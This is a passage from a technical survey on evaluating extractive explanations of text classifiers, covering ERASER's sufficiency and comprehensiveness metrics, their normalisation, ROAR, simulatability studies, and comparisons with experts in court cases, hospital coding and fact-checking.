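The way evidence is merged still affects which words are highlighted. In the English posts, the majority version and the cross-entropy version highlighted quite different words, with an average IoU of 0.42. For example, two annotators labelled a post insulting liberals and attacking immigrants and Muslims as hate speech. The third labelled it offensive and was the only one to mark "idiot", "culture" and "refugees". The majority version highlighted exactly the six words that at least two annotators had marked and chose "hate speech". The cross-entropy version highlighted all nine words that anyone had marked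 and chose "offensive". Measured against the majority's six words, its token F1 would be 0.80, and it would lose the other 0.20 only for including the three words that the third annotator had marked.

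## Testing whether the classifier relied on the extract

To test whether the classifier relied on an extract, researchers usually change the document and run the classifier again, because agreement with people's choices can't show this. They delete the extract to see how far the classifier's confidence in the label falls, or delete everything else to see how much confidence remains.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

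The usual formulas come from ERASER, the benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues. Let m(x) be the classifier's probability for the label it predicted from the full document x, and let r be the extract. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x \ r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

where x \ r is the document without the extract, and every term refers to the same label. High comprehensiveness is good because it means that deleting the extract lowered the classifier's confidence. For sufficiency a low value is good, despite the name.

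Not everyone follows this convention. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) reverses the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) uses 1 − max(0, m(x) − m(r)), which is also better when higher but can't exceed 1. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives both the original formula and its reverse. A sufficiency of 0.1 can therefore be good in one paper and very poor in another.

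Take again the review whose five sentences score 0.95, 0.90, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.35, with the top two as the extract.

| Text given to the classifier | Positive score |
|---|---|
| All five sentences | 0.58 |
| The top two only | 0.925 |
| The other three only | 0.35 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.23, as before. Sufficiency is 0.58 − 0.925 = −0.345 by ERASER's formula, or +0.345 with the sign reversed. It is 1 by Carton and colleagues' formula.

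The negative value means that the classifier is more confident about the extract than about the whole review. ERASER's formula ranks this above an extract that reproduces the score exactly, although the confidence rose only because the extract leaves out three sentences that lean negative. Sentence 1 alone would score even better, at −0.37. Sentences 2 and 3 together average 0.60 and represent the close decision much more fairly, but they score worse, with a sufficiency of only −0.02. A negative value therefore shows that the extract is enough to produce the label but overstates the case for it. Someone who wants an extract that represents the decision should use the size of the difference and ignore its sign, as DecSum does. Carton and colleagues' version doesn't reward overshooting, but it hides the overshoot by giving every such extract a 1.

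Overshooting is common when a method searches for the words with the best sufficiency. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) ran such a search for a BERT classifier of clinical trial reports. On average, the classifier was 21 percentage points more confident with only the selected words than with the full input.

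### Correcting for the default answer

A classifier assigns some probability to each label even when the text is empty, and this affects both scores. In an example from Carton and colleagues, annotators looking for personal attacks highlighted nothing in a harmless Wikipedia comment that ends "have a good one". The classifier predicts "no attack" for both the comment and an empty text, so the empty extract has a sufficiency of 0.971 and a comprehensiveness of 0.

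Carton and colleagues therefore compare each score with the null difference, m(x) − m(∅), where ∅ is an empty text. (They set it to zero if it is negative.) If S and C are their versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, then

normalised sufficiency = (S(r) − S(∅)) / (1 − S(∅))

normalised comprehensiveness = C(r) / (m(x) − m(∅))

and they cut off both results at 0 and 1. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* uses the same idea for court cases, with a fully masked text as the empty one.

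The earlier three-sentence review shows the effect. The classifier gave a "negative" probability of 0.95 to the full review, 0.35 to the remark about muddy sound alone, and 0.30 to an empty text. The remark has a sufficiency of 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, but the empty text already has a sufficiency of 0.35, so the remark's normalised value is only 0.05/0.65, or 0.08. Deleting the two sentences about wasted time gives a comprehensiveness of 0.60, or 0.92 after normalisation.

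Normalisation matters most when comparing classifiers. Without it, human evidence seemed more sufficient for weak models than for strong ones. Normalising corrected this trend but can introduce errors of its own. On short film-review snippets, a logistic regression model (a simple classifier based on weighted word counts) often gave its label a probability of only 0.5 to 0.7, so the null difference was small and dividing by it produced very high scores. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) used toy models to show that the highest and lowest possible removal scores depend on how a model works internally, so raw scores from different models may not be comparable. Its normalised measure allows such comparisons but takes a lot of computation.

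### ERASER's results on long documents

DeYoung and colleagues tested three ways of ranking words: attention, gradients and LIME. They measured comprehensiveness by deleting the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens and averaging the drops in confidence. They measured sufficiency by keeping only those tokens. They repeated both tests with random rankings for comparison. The last column of the table shows agreement with human evidence.

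| Documents (average length) | Ranking | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (774 tokens) | Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| | Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| | LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| | Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |
| Wikipedia articles with a yes/no question (3,583) | Attention | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.525 |
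| | Gradients | 0.024 | 0.031 | 0.072 |
| | LIME | 0.028 | −0.154 | 0.073 |
| | Random | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.074 |
| Clinical trial reports (4,761) | Attention | −0.002 | −0.023 | 0.506 |
| | Gradients | 0.046 | −0.138 | 0.016 |
| | LIME | 0.006 | −0.128 | 0.014 |
| | Random | −0.001 | −0.026 | 0.014 |

On film reviews, the order of the three methods by comprehensiveness is the reverse of their order by agreement with people. On the trial reports, attention identified the evidence people chose far better than chance, yet deleting the words it ranked highest left the classifier's confidence unchanged. This is direct evidence that a ranking can be plausible to people without being faithful to the classifier.

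The low scores on the two longer datasets probably have more to do with the classifiers than with the explanations. A removal test can detect little if the classifier has learned little from the document. BERT could not process such long texts, so DeYoung and colleagues used an older kind of network, which reached an F1 of only 0.43 on the trial reports and 0.47 on the Wikipedia questions, compared with 0.97 for film reviews.

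DeYoung and colleagues did not compute these scores for select-then-predict models, which they regarded as faithful by construction. The benchmark therefore does not check the extracts built into these models, which Jacovi and Goldberg wanted researchers to test.

### Human evidence in the same tests

Human evidence should score well on sufficiency and comprehensiveness if it is a reliable standard for judging explanations. Carton and colleagues tested this on six datasets with four kinds of classifier and found that it often scores poorly. With RoBERTa, the most accurate of the four, comprehensiveness before normalisation was only about 0.3 to 0.5. Sufficiency was 0.85 for a reading-comprehension task and 0.77 for E-SNLI, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In five of the six datasets, human evidence was less sufficient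 for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests, another older type of classifier.

Their examples suggest several reasons for low scores. In one, the claim is that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The annotator marked the passage with the release date but not the album's title, and sufficiency was 0.005. In another, a comment contains two personal attacks and the annotator marked only one. The marked attack was fully sufficient, but comprehensiveness was 0.001 because the other attack still produced the label. Sometimes the problem is in the classifier. In one E-SNLI pair, one sentence says that a man sits on a couch and the other says that he is lying down on it. The marked words are enough for a person to see the contradiction, but RoBERTa had not learned to recognize it, and sufficiency was 0.002.

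Evidence can have low sufficiency and still be good for classification. In four of the six datasets, RoBERTa was more accurate with the human evidence alone than with the full text in at least one of two set-ups (with or without training on evidence alone). For the reading-comprehension task, a sufficiency of 0.85 went with higher accuracy, while nearly the same sufficiency on film-review snippets went with lower accuracy. The formula compares predictions with the one from the full text, even when that one is wrong, so sufficiency is low if the evidence alone leads the classifier to the correct label instead.

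Carton and colleagues also removed random parts of the human evidence to see how quickly the scores fell. On film reviews, sufficiency fell slowly, so the classifier did not need many of the marked words. Comprehensiveness fell quickly, because returning a few marked words to the rest of the review restored much of the classifier's original confidence. Both results suggest that the marked passages often repeat one another.

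The scores also changed during training, even after accuracy had levelled off. Carton and colleagues warn that these fluctuations could determine which of two explanation methods scores higher when the two are close.

### Texts unlike the training data

Removal tests can also leave broken text, so a drop in confidence might come from the strangeness of the remaining text rather than the loss of information.

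The clearest demonstration uses photographs. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) blanked out 90% of the pixels at random, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. They then trained a new classifier on photographs blanked out in the same way, and it reached 63.53%. The photographs still held most of the information needed to classify them, and the first classifier had failed because it had never seen such images.

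Hase and colleagues don't find this argument sufficient, because for a particular trained model, replacing part of the input clearly caused the drop. A model trained on such inputs would be a different model. They object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its data, while its response to unfamiliar fragments depends partly on chance, such as its random starting weights. For example, a model trained to classify single words isn't trained on the placeholder that replaces a deleted word. Its output for the placeholder can't have come from the data, yet every removal score would depend on it.

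One proposal is to add a shortened copy of every text to the training data, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy on normal texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets. It also changed the removal scores a great deal. On yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles, the best comprehensiveness that a search method could find fell from 73 to 48 points. The higher score for the model trained without these copies must have come partly from its erratic response to fragments.

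This remedy works only for someone who can train the classifier, so it doesn't help a hospital that has to explain one already in use. A tester can at least choose how to delete text. When Hase and colleagues removed random words from short film reviews, setting the words' vectors to zero lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10 points more than replacing the same words with the standard placeholder. Deleting whole sentences should distort the text less, as Rychener and colleagues found, but a classifier of forty-page judgments was probably never trained on a document of three sentences.

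### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' solution was RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). They rank the parts of every training and test input by importance, delete the highest-ranked share, train models from scratch on what is left and measure their accuracy. A good ranking should make accuracy fall quickly. They tested this on artificial data with 16 features, using a ranking that put the only four informative features last. Accuracy fell early without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed up until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to disappear.

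The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a retrained model, not the one whose decision needed explaining. Hooker and colleagues concede this but argue that if accuracy drops, the deleted parts were very likely informative to the original model as well. This is plausible for a good classifier but doesn't follow in general. For example, Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary model relied on "Iran" but displayed "disappointed" as its explanation. Deleting words like "disappointed" would make a retrained model less accurate, and ROAR would count this in favour of explanations that misdescribe the original model.

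ROAR can also miss evidence that the original model used. If a review contains two versions of the same complaint and the extract includes only one, the retrained model can rely on the other and lose no accuracy. Hooker and colleagues address this by testing several levels of deletion, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy is gone. But the result is still an average over many documents, as Hase and colleagues point out, so it can't show whether a particular extract is faithful. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that the method has a persistent bias related to how blurry the attributions are.

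### Higher scores for the same explanations

Hsia and colleagues showed that a developer can raise removal scores without changing any prediction or explanation on normal documents. They trained a BERT model to recognise whether a text is a full document, an extract or a document with its extract deleted. The system returns the original classifier's output for a full document, 100% confidence in the label for an extract, and 0% for a document with the extract deleted. The table shows the results for film reviews, where each explanation consists of 10% of the tokens.

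| Words chosen by | Comprehensiveness before | Comprehensiveness after |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random choice | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The classifier's F1 was 92.4 throughout. Random words scored higher with the trick than any real method did without it. Sufficiency rose much less, by 0.05 on average, because the original classifier's confidence on the extracts was already 85.8%.

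With Hsia and colleagues' sign for sufficiency, the two scores together can't exceed 1. Their sum is

(m(r) − m(x)) + (m(x) − m(x \ r)) = m(r) − m(x \ r)

so the classifier's confidence in the full document cancels out. What remains depends only on how it treats two kinds of cut-up text, and a developer can change that without touching its behaviour on real documents.

The trick requires changing the classifier, so the experiment is more relevant to comparing classifiers than to comparing two explanation methods on one fixed classifier, where neither method can alter the model's responses. But a milder version of the problem arises there too. Hase and colleagues included a method that tries many random sets of words and keeps the one with the best score. On sufficiency, it beat LIME in nine of ten comparisons. The method uses no information about which words matter beyond the score itself.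 MaRC, which optimises both quantities directly, has the same advantage in these tests.

The tests don't always agree. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites a finding that the explanations that score best on one measure, the share of tokens that must be removed before the label flips, may score worst on sufficiency.

### The effect of the remaining text

Sufficiency also depends on sentences outside the extract. If the three weaker sentences of the five-sentence review had each scored 0.90, the full review would score 0.91. The sufficiency of the same two-sentence extract would then change from −0.345 to −0.015, although the extract's own score would not change.

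*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* proposes renaming the measure "contextual impact" for this reason. The paper applied it to evidence chosen by people, using four transformers and six datasets. For most of the models, the tenth of texts with the highest values had more correct predictions than the tenth with the lowest. The reverse would be expected if a low value meant that the evidence was informative. The paper concludes that a high value reflects the influence of the surrounding text and is a weak indicator of how good the evidence is.

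Part of this pattern may arise because the paper measures confidence in the correct label, whereas ERASER uses the predicted one. When a prediction is wrong, confidence in the correct label is already low for the full text and can't fall much further, so high values will tend to occur with correct predictions regardless of the evidence. The five-sentence example supports the new name better than the correlation does.

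### Asking people to predict the classifier's output

Another kind of test measures whether an explanation helps people predict the classifier's label. Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, showed crowd workers a text with 10 or 20 highlighted words and asked them to guess the label the classifier had given it, even if that label was wrong. The sample deliberately included many misclassified texts. For film reviews, workers guessed correctly 52% of the time with random highlights, 85% with highlights chosen by LIME or gradients, and 87% with the words whose deletion lowered the classifier's confidence most.

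Explanations that did better in deletion tests tended to help people more, but the correlation was moderate. On film reviews that the classifier got wrong, it was 0.29 or 0.37, depending on the type of error. On those the classifier got right, it was about 0.15, probably because workers could guess the label from the review itself. Faithful words could also mislead workers. In one review that the classifier wrongly labelled positive, these words included "quentin" and "clint", names it had learned to associate with praise, but most workers guessed "negative".

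Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, object that the explanation in Nguyen's design can reveal the answer. A reader who sees "hilarious" highlighted will guess "positive" without learning anything about how the classifier works. An extract from SCC would have the same problem, since it consists of the sentences that score highest for the winning label.

They therefore tested 32 trained students in two ways. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new texts. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted again for the same new texts. The model got half of the texts in this test wrong, so knowing the true label did not help. In the counterfactual test, students saw a text and the model's prediction, and predicted what the model would output after some words changed, first without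 an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

For film-review excerpts, students answered correctly about 63% of the time before seeing explanations. LIME raised this by 1 percentage point, and a combination of four methods raised it by 3.8. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the margins of error were around 10 points, so a modest benefit remains possible. For a table of personal data, LIME raised accuracy by 11 points. The students' ratings of the explanations did not reliably predict whether they answered correctly.

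The experiment used single-sentence excerpts, so it doesn't test extracts from documents. But the counterfactual question would suit such extracts well. Someone who sees the top two sentences of the five-sentence review will correctly guess that its label is "positive", but would probably say, incorrectly, that the label would stay the same without the first sentence.

Because such experiments are expensive, some researchers have replaced the people with language models. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that these models can predict the classifier's labels well without using the explanations. The classifier had mislabelled half of the test texts, so always giving the true label would match it 50% of the time. Yet on several datasets, a language model that knew only the task and the names of the labels matched the classifier more than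 70% of the time, perhaps because both made mistakes on the same difficult texts. Adding explanations helped three of the four language models only slightly.

An earlier remedy was to rename the labels "Class_0", "Class_1" and so on, so that a language model couldn't solve the task on its own. Poché and colleagues then tried an "explanation" consisting only of the predicted label's real name. It beat every other concept-based method they tested, because it revealed what the anonymous labels stood for.

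## Comparisons with experts in law, medicine and fact-checking

Almost anyone can tell whether a sentence praises a film, but it takes training to tell whether a fact in a court case points to a breach of human rights, or whether a line in a hospital record justifies a billing code. Experts' time is expensive, so studies in these fields usually compare extracts with the choices of very few people, sometimes only one.

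### Ten cases from the European Court of Human Rights

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They built a new dataset because many "no violation" labels in earlier ones were wrong. In one earlier dataset, only 652 of the 3,549 training cases with that label were real non-violations. Most of the others were applications that the Court had declared inadmissible without ruling on the complaint. The experiments used 1,573 violation cases and 1,573 non-violation cases. The classifier, a version of BERT trained on legal text, reached an F1 of 0.77. It did better on the right to private and family life (0.83) than on the right to a fair trial (0.76), perhaps because fair-trial cases depend more on procedure.

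The evidence was extracted with two methods, MaRC, which optimises a mask over the text, and ISR, which selects from the outputs of several attribution methods. The table compares them with two of the attribution methods that ISR uses and with random selection. Higher values are better in every column except the last.

| Extract chosen by | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness | F1 from the extract alone | F1 without the extract |
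|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

MaRC clearly leads in the first two columns, but it searches for masks that do well on much the same measures. Attention did far better when the classifier had to find the correct label from the extract alone. Attention also came first when Namazov and colleagues deleted equal shares of text and retrained the classifier, a test in which ISR beat MaRC. Deleting random passages already gave a comprehensiveness of 0.45, so part of every score in that column probably reflects damage to the text rather than the loss of evidence.

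Two legal experts then worked on ten cases, five for each of the two rights. Expert A read the facts of each case, knowing which right was at issue and that the Court had found a violation, and marked the text that supported this outcome. Expert B saw only the extracted text, whether from Expert A, MaRC or ISR, and judged whether the passages together supported the finding of a violation and whether they were sufficient to infer one. Expert B found seven of MaRC's ten extracts and nine of ISR's neither supportive nor sufficient. Namazov and colleagues describe Expert A's extracts as far more sufficient, although Expert A marked less text than MaRC did (3,959 tokens against 5,183).

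### Broken fragments or different reasons

Expert B complained mainly that the extracts made no sense. Both methods select runs of tokens regardless of sentence boundaries, so the expert had to judge fragments such as "stated that, based", and key facts were sometimes cut off in the middle. This part of the failure is a presentation problem, which a developer could try to fix by showing the whole sentence around each fragment.

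Completing the sentences wouldn't always help. ISR's extract from *Malayevy v. Russia*, a dispute over a flat in Moscow, consists of 25 passages, and 14 of them contain a paragraph number. A typical one is "000 . 8 . on 28", which joins the end of one paragraph to the date that opens the next. Completing these sentences would give a reader the opening of nearly every paragraph, which would be readable but would hardly single out any part of the text. The classifier may really have responded to paragraph breaks, or the attribution methods may score punctuation too highly.

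An earlier round of the study offers some evidence that many passages were also irrelevant. Experts judged single passages from five other cases, and could consult the surrounding text to follow the story. By majority vote, only 13 of MaRC's 159 passages and 8 of ISR's 170 supported the outcome. However, under the guidelines, experts had to reject a passage that left out context it needed, and the counts don't separate those passages from irrelevant ones. The experts' agreement (alpha) was 0.73 for MaRC and 0.53 for ISR. Namazov and colleagues dropped this test from the main evaluation because single passages conveyed so little about the outcome.

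Expert A's choices differ from the automatic extracts in that they are mostly whole paragraphs or long parts of them, and they keep the order of events, which matters in fair-trial cases. But not every automatic extract was nonsense. In *Bul'ková v. Slovakia*, which also began with a dispute over a flat, MaRC picked out several adjourned hearings, which seem relevant to a complaint about delay.

Ten cases are enough to show that the extracts often fail a legal reader, but too few to estimate how often. If the ten were a random sample, seven failures would be compatible with a true failure rate from about 35% to 93%. Ten cases are also too few to establish that MaRC is better than ISR. If the two methods differed on only two cases, there would be a 50% chance of the same method doing better on both, even if the methods were equally good. The sample may also be unusual, since ISR selected about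 11 passages per case here, compared with 45 per case over the whole test set. The Court had found a violation in all ten cases, so the experts never judged an extract for the opposite outcome.

Namazov and colleagues hoped that language models could replace Expert B as a judge. They gave the same 30 extracts to three open-weight models, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Gemma 2. Llama agreed most with the expert, with a kappa of 0.40 on sufficiency and 0.29 on support when given no examples. Gemma's values were −0.03 and −0.23, slightly worse than chance. Including some of Expert B's verdicts as examples raised Gemma's agreement but lowered Llama's. Most of the margins of error include zero, and all three models are much weaker than current ones, so the results are a poor guide to how well a language model could judge extracts today.

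### Whole paragraphs from the same court

Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021), in *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, avoided fragments by extracting whole paragraphs. The Court sets out the facts of a case in numbered paragraphs, which usually make sense by themselves. The model predicted which of 40 articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the applicant claimed the state had violated, an easier task than predicting the ruling.

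It is a select-then-predict model. It gives every paragraph a score between 0 and 1, keeps those above 0.5 and classifies the case from them. A penalty during training,

|T − (share of paragraphs kept)|

with T set to 0.3, stops it from keeping everything. The best version also had to classify better from its own selection than from a random selection of about the same size.

Chalkidis and colleagues used two references for comparison. The first is the set of paragraphs that the Court cites in its reasoning, which a program can collect automatically. The second is the set of paragraphs that a legal expert marked as relevant in 50 cases. The table shows precision at matched length for those 50 cases, in percent.

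| Paragraphs chosen by | Match with the Court's citations | Match with the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 30.2 | 35.1 |
| Model with the length penalty only | 43.1 | 51.9 |
| Model also compared with random selections | 45.1 | 53.6 |
| Model trained on the Court's citations | 43.1 | 51.4 |

All the models beat chance, but the differences between them are no larger than the variation between training runs. The best match with the expert, corrected for chance in the same way as the film-review scores, is about 0.29, roughly half of what SCC and the improved ExHiT reached. Broken text can't be the cause of this lower score. The expert found that the model was misled by certain kinds of language. For example, it treated mentions of health problems and medical examinations as support for a claim of torture, even where the facts gave no concrete evidence of torture.

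On the same 50 cases, the expert predicted the alleged violations from the facts with an F1 of 92.3%, and the best model reached 87.6%. The model came close to the expert on the labels but chose rather different paragraphs. The overlap between their choices probably understates how convincing the model's extracts are, because the expert marked every relevant paragraph but on review thought that a subset would often have been enough to justify the claim. Only one expert marked the paragraphs, so it is unknown how closely a second lawyer would have agreed. Chalkidis and colleagues also picked cases about rights that depend heavily on the facts, which should make the evidence easier to find.

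The extracts did fairly well in removal tests. Over the full test set, the best version had an F1 of 72.8% when given the whole case, 70.5% when given only its selected paragraphs and 55.9% when given only the others. A random classifier scored 30.8%, so the paragraphs left out still contained much usable information. The model also doesn't fully guarantee that its predictions depend only on the selected paragraphs, as a select-then-predict design should. Two transformer layers mix the paragraph vectors before the selection, and Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledge that information from discarded paragraphs probably leaks into the kept ones.

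Changes in training can affect such explanations without changing the classifier's accuracy. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) added a penalty against stereotypes to a classifier of the same court's cases. Its explanations became less sufficient in all five training runs, while its classification performance stayed the same.

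### Appeals in India

The best-known collection outside Europe has about 35,000 cases from the Supreme Court of India. In *ILDC for CJPE*, Malik, Sanjay and colleagues (2021) trained models on it to predict whether the Court would accept or reject an appeal. The best model was right in 78% of cases, compared with 94% for legal experts. They also found that the algorithm's explanations differed significantly from the experts'. According to the survey *Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models for artificial intelligence* (2023), the experts ranked their explanations by importance for the judgment. With these rankings, a comparison can give more weight to missing the decisive passage than to missing a minor one, which a yes-or-no label for each sentence doesn't allow.

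Exploration Lab's *Court Judgment Prediction with Explanation (CJPE)*, written by the makers of the collection, defines the task's explanation as the crucial sentences that lead to the predicted decision. This definition does not separate the sentences that led to the model's prediction from those that led to the judges' decision, and experts can identify only the latter.

Researchers still rely on the expert-annotated part, although it contains only 56 cases. *Vichara* (2026) presents a newer system for predicting and explaining Indian appeals, and tests it on those 56 cases and on 3,044 from a larger collection called PredEx. The paper that introduced PredEx, *Legal Judgment Reimagined* (2024), still picks out key sentences but also trains language models to predict and explain together.

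### Evidence for hospital codes

When a patient leaves hospital, staff translate the discharge summary into codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the hospital uses for purposes such as billing. There are thousands of codes, and each one a classifier assigns needs its own evidence. Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, collected such evidence for 150 summaries from a Boston hospital.

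An annotator with a medical degree saw each summary with its codes and highlighted every word, phrase or sentence that supported one of them. This produced 5,391 passages, about 36 per summary. An older dataset, MDACE, has 14 per summary and often only one per code. For 199 of the 2,422 codes in the new dataset, the summary contained no evidence. Li and colleagues attribute this mostly to mistakes by the hospital's coders. No extract could justify those codes, and a classifier trained on such records may learn to assign codes that the text doesn't support.

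A second annotator, also medically trained, marked some of the codes in 13 summaries as a check. The token F1 between the two was 53%, and the F1 for whole passages was 32%. Much of the disagreement was about how much to mark. On average, the second annotator marked 80% of the words the first had marked, but the first marked only 44% of the words the second had marked. The first annotator's markings serve as the reference.

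Some of the markings are also doubtful. They include aspirin and clopidogrel as evidence for long-term use of anticoagulants, but these are antiplatelet drugs and have their own codes in the American version of the ICD. A classifier would lose points for correctly leaving them out.

Li and colleagues compared the human evidence with three kinds of automatic evidence. The simplest comes from linking names in the text to codes, so that "T2DM" counts as evidence for type 2 diabetes. The second comes from language models that were given a summary and one of its codes and asked to quote the supporting passages. The third is the 200 tokens with the highest attention weights in a classifier. The table gives F1 in percent.

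| Source of the evidence | Whole passages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Names linked to codes | 10.3 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 2-Flash | 21.6 | 30.1 |
| Llama 3.3 | 18.6 | 27.8 |
| Attention in PLM-ICD, a transformer | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Attention in LAAT, an older network | 0.7 | 5.0 |

The language models clearly matched the annotator best, but the cut-off lowered the scores for attention. The annotator marked roughly 13 tokens per code, so a classifier that highlights 200 tokens per code would have a precision of about 7% and an F1 of about 12% even if it included all the human evidence. With 50 tokens, and only the 50 most common codes, PLM-ICD's token score rose to 9.5%. That is still far below Gemini's, so the cut-off doesn't explain the whole gap.

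The scores for linked names are also too low. In one summary, the hospital had used a code for slipping or tripping, but the linking dataset assigned every mention of a fall to the code for repeated falls, so the right words counted as evidence for the wrong code.

Only the attention-based evidence went through removal tests. When PLM-ICD was given only its 200 most-attended tokens (11% to 16% of the text), its precision fell by about 10% for the 50 most common codes and by about 25% for the full set. These tokens therefore held much of the information the classifier relied on, though they hardly resembled what the annotator had marked. Removing the most-attended tokens hurt PLM-ICD's performance less than LAAT's, and Li and colleagues suggest that PLM-ICD is better at finding useful information in the remaining text. Gemini received the codes along with the summary instead of assigning them,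 so the passages it quoted are evidence for a code and don't explain any classifier's decision.

When Gemini's instructions included examples of the annotator's work from five summaries, its token score rose from 27.0% to 53.8% for high blood pressure and from 35.8% to 45.8% for long-term use of anticoagulants. The examples probably helped by showing which kinds of mention to include and where to begin and end a quotation, since five summaries are too few to teach much medicine. Part of the original mismatch therefore probably came from these conventions.

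Li and colleagues then trained models on the quotations Gemini had produced without examples. Training PLM-ICD to attend to these quotations raised its token match by only about one point and barely changed its coding performance. A different model, trained to label each passage directly with a code, matched the annotator's passages better than Gemini did (26.5% against 18.2%), but its macro-F1 for assigning codes was 53.5%, compared with 61.1% for a PLM-ICD trained on the same summaries.

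### Journalists' justifications

In fact-checking, researchers can get expert explanations without paying anyone to mark text. The American site PolitiFact publishes a long report on each claim, ending with a short justification of the verdict. Atanasova and colleagues used about 12,700 of these reports. The reports average 39 sentences, and the justifications average four.

Because a justification is newly written text, it doesn't identify any sentences in the report. Atanasova and colleagues therefore searched each report for the four sentences that together shared the most word pairs with the justification, as measured by ROUGE-2, and trained a model to select them. The same four sentences give an approximate ceiling for any extract. (The search adds one sentence at a time, so it may miss a slightly better set.)

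One model learns only to extract sentences, and another learns to extract them and predict the verdict together. In the second model, the two tasks share part of the network, and training minimises a weighted sum of their errors. The table shows how much each model's extracted sentences overlap with the journalists' justifications.

| Extract | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four sentences of the report | 28.1 | 7.0 | 24.4 |
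| Model trained only to extract | 35.7 | 13.5 | 31.6 |
| Model trained on both tasks | 35.1 | 12.9 | 30.9 |
| Four best-matching sentences (the ceiling) | 43.6 | 22.2 | 39.3 |

The models closed a little under half the gap between the score for the first four sentences and the ceiling. The ceiling is far below 100 because a journalist who weighs the evidence writes sentences that the report doesn't contain. In one example, the claim was that America's last major oil spill from a drilling accident happened in 1969. The report lists later spills and quotes scientists on the damage smaller ones can do, but the conclusion that singling out 1969 "makes no sense" appears only in the justification.

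The verdict predictions show the same pattern. Across the six possible verdicts, the classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.313 with the full report, 0.300 with the four best-matching sentences and 0.443 with the journalist's justification. Some of the justification's advantage may come from phrases that nearly state the verdict. The dataset's creators removed sentences containing the label or similar words, but they left in "not factually correct".

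Training on both tasks improved the verdicts slightly, to 0.323, and lowered the overlap with the journalists' justifications. One example, a claim that over half of 1.3 million temporary mortgage modifications had defaulted, suggests why a lower overlap can be harmless. The journalist's justification mostly repeats the claim, and so does the first model's extract, which therefore scored high. The second model's extract included the number of cancelled trials, 699,924, which is slightly more than half. Readers can use that number to check the claim, but including it did not raise the ROUGE score.

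People's judgements also slightly favoured the second model over the first. Three annotators ranked the explanations of 40 claims from 1 (best). For overall quality, the journalists' justifications had an average rank of 1.58, the second model's extracts 1.90 and the first model's 2.03. In another test, two annotators read only the explanation and judged whether the claim was true or false. Both were right for 40% of the justifications, 30% of the second model's extracts and 24% of the first model's. The difference between the models is only about five explanations, and the annotators often disagreed. Agreement (alpha) was 0.32 on overall quality and slightly below zero on whether an explanation contradicted itself or the claim.

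Atanasova and colleagues didn't test whether the verdict depended on the extract. The second model reads the whole report and produces the verdict and the extract in parallel, so the verdict could depend on sentences that aren't in the extract.

### How much the evidence resembles the label

The evidence for a hospital code is often another name for the condition it records. "HTN" in a discharge summary is nearly all a coder needs to code high blood pressure, and Gemini, when given examples, reached an exact-match F1 of 60% on such evidence. Its score was 13% for long-term use of anticoagulants, where the evidence is a list of drugs and doses. Evidence in court cases is mostly of this harder kind. A single adjourned hearing doesn't violate anyone's rights, but many over several years may, and a selector that scores each passage separately will tend to miss this. Fact-checks are harder still,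 because the sentence that settles the matter may not exist until the journalist writes the justification.

The experts in most of these studies also knew the label before they chose their evidence, but Chalkidis and colleagues' expert had to work out the alleged violations from the facts, as the classifier did. That makes the comparison fairer to the classifier. The study also found a reason for disagreement that isn't in the text. According to the expert, lawyers may advise an applicant not to allege torture without documents to prove it, so the facts can point clearly to a violation that the application never mentions.

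## Language models that quote their own evidence

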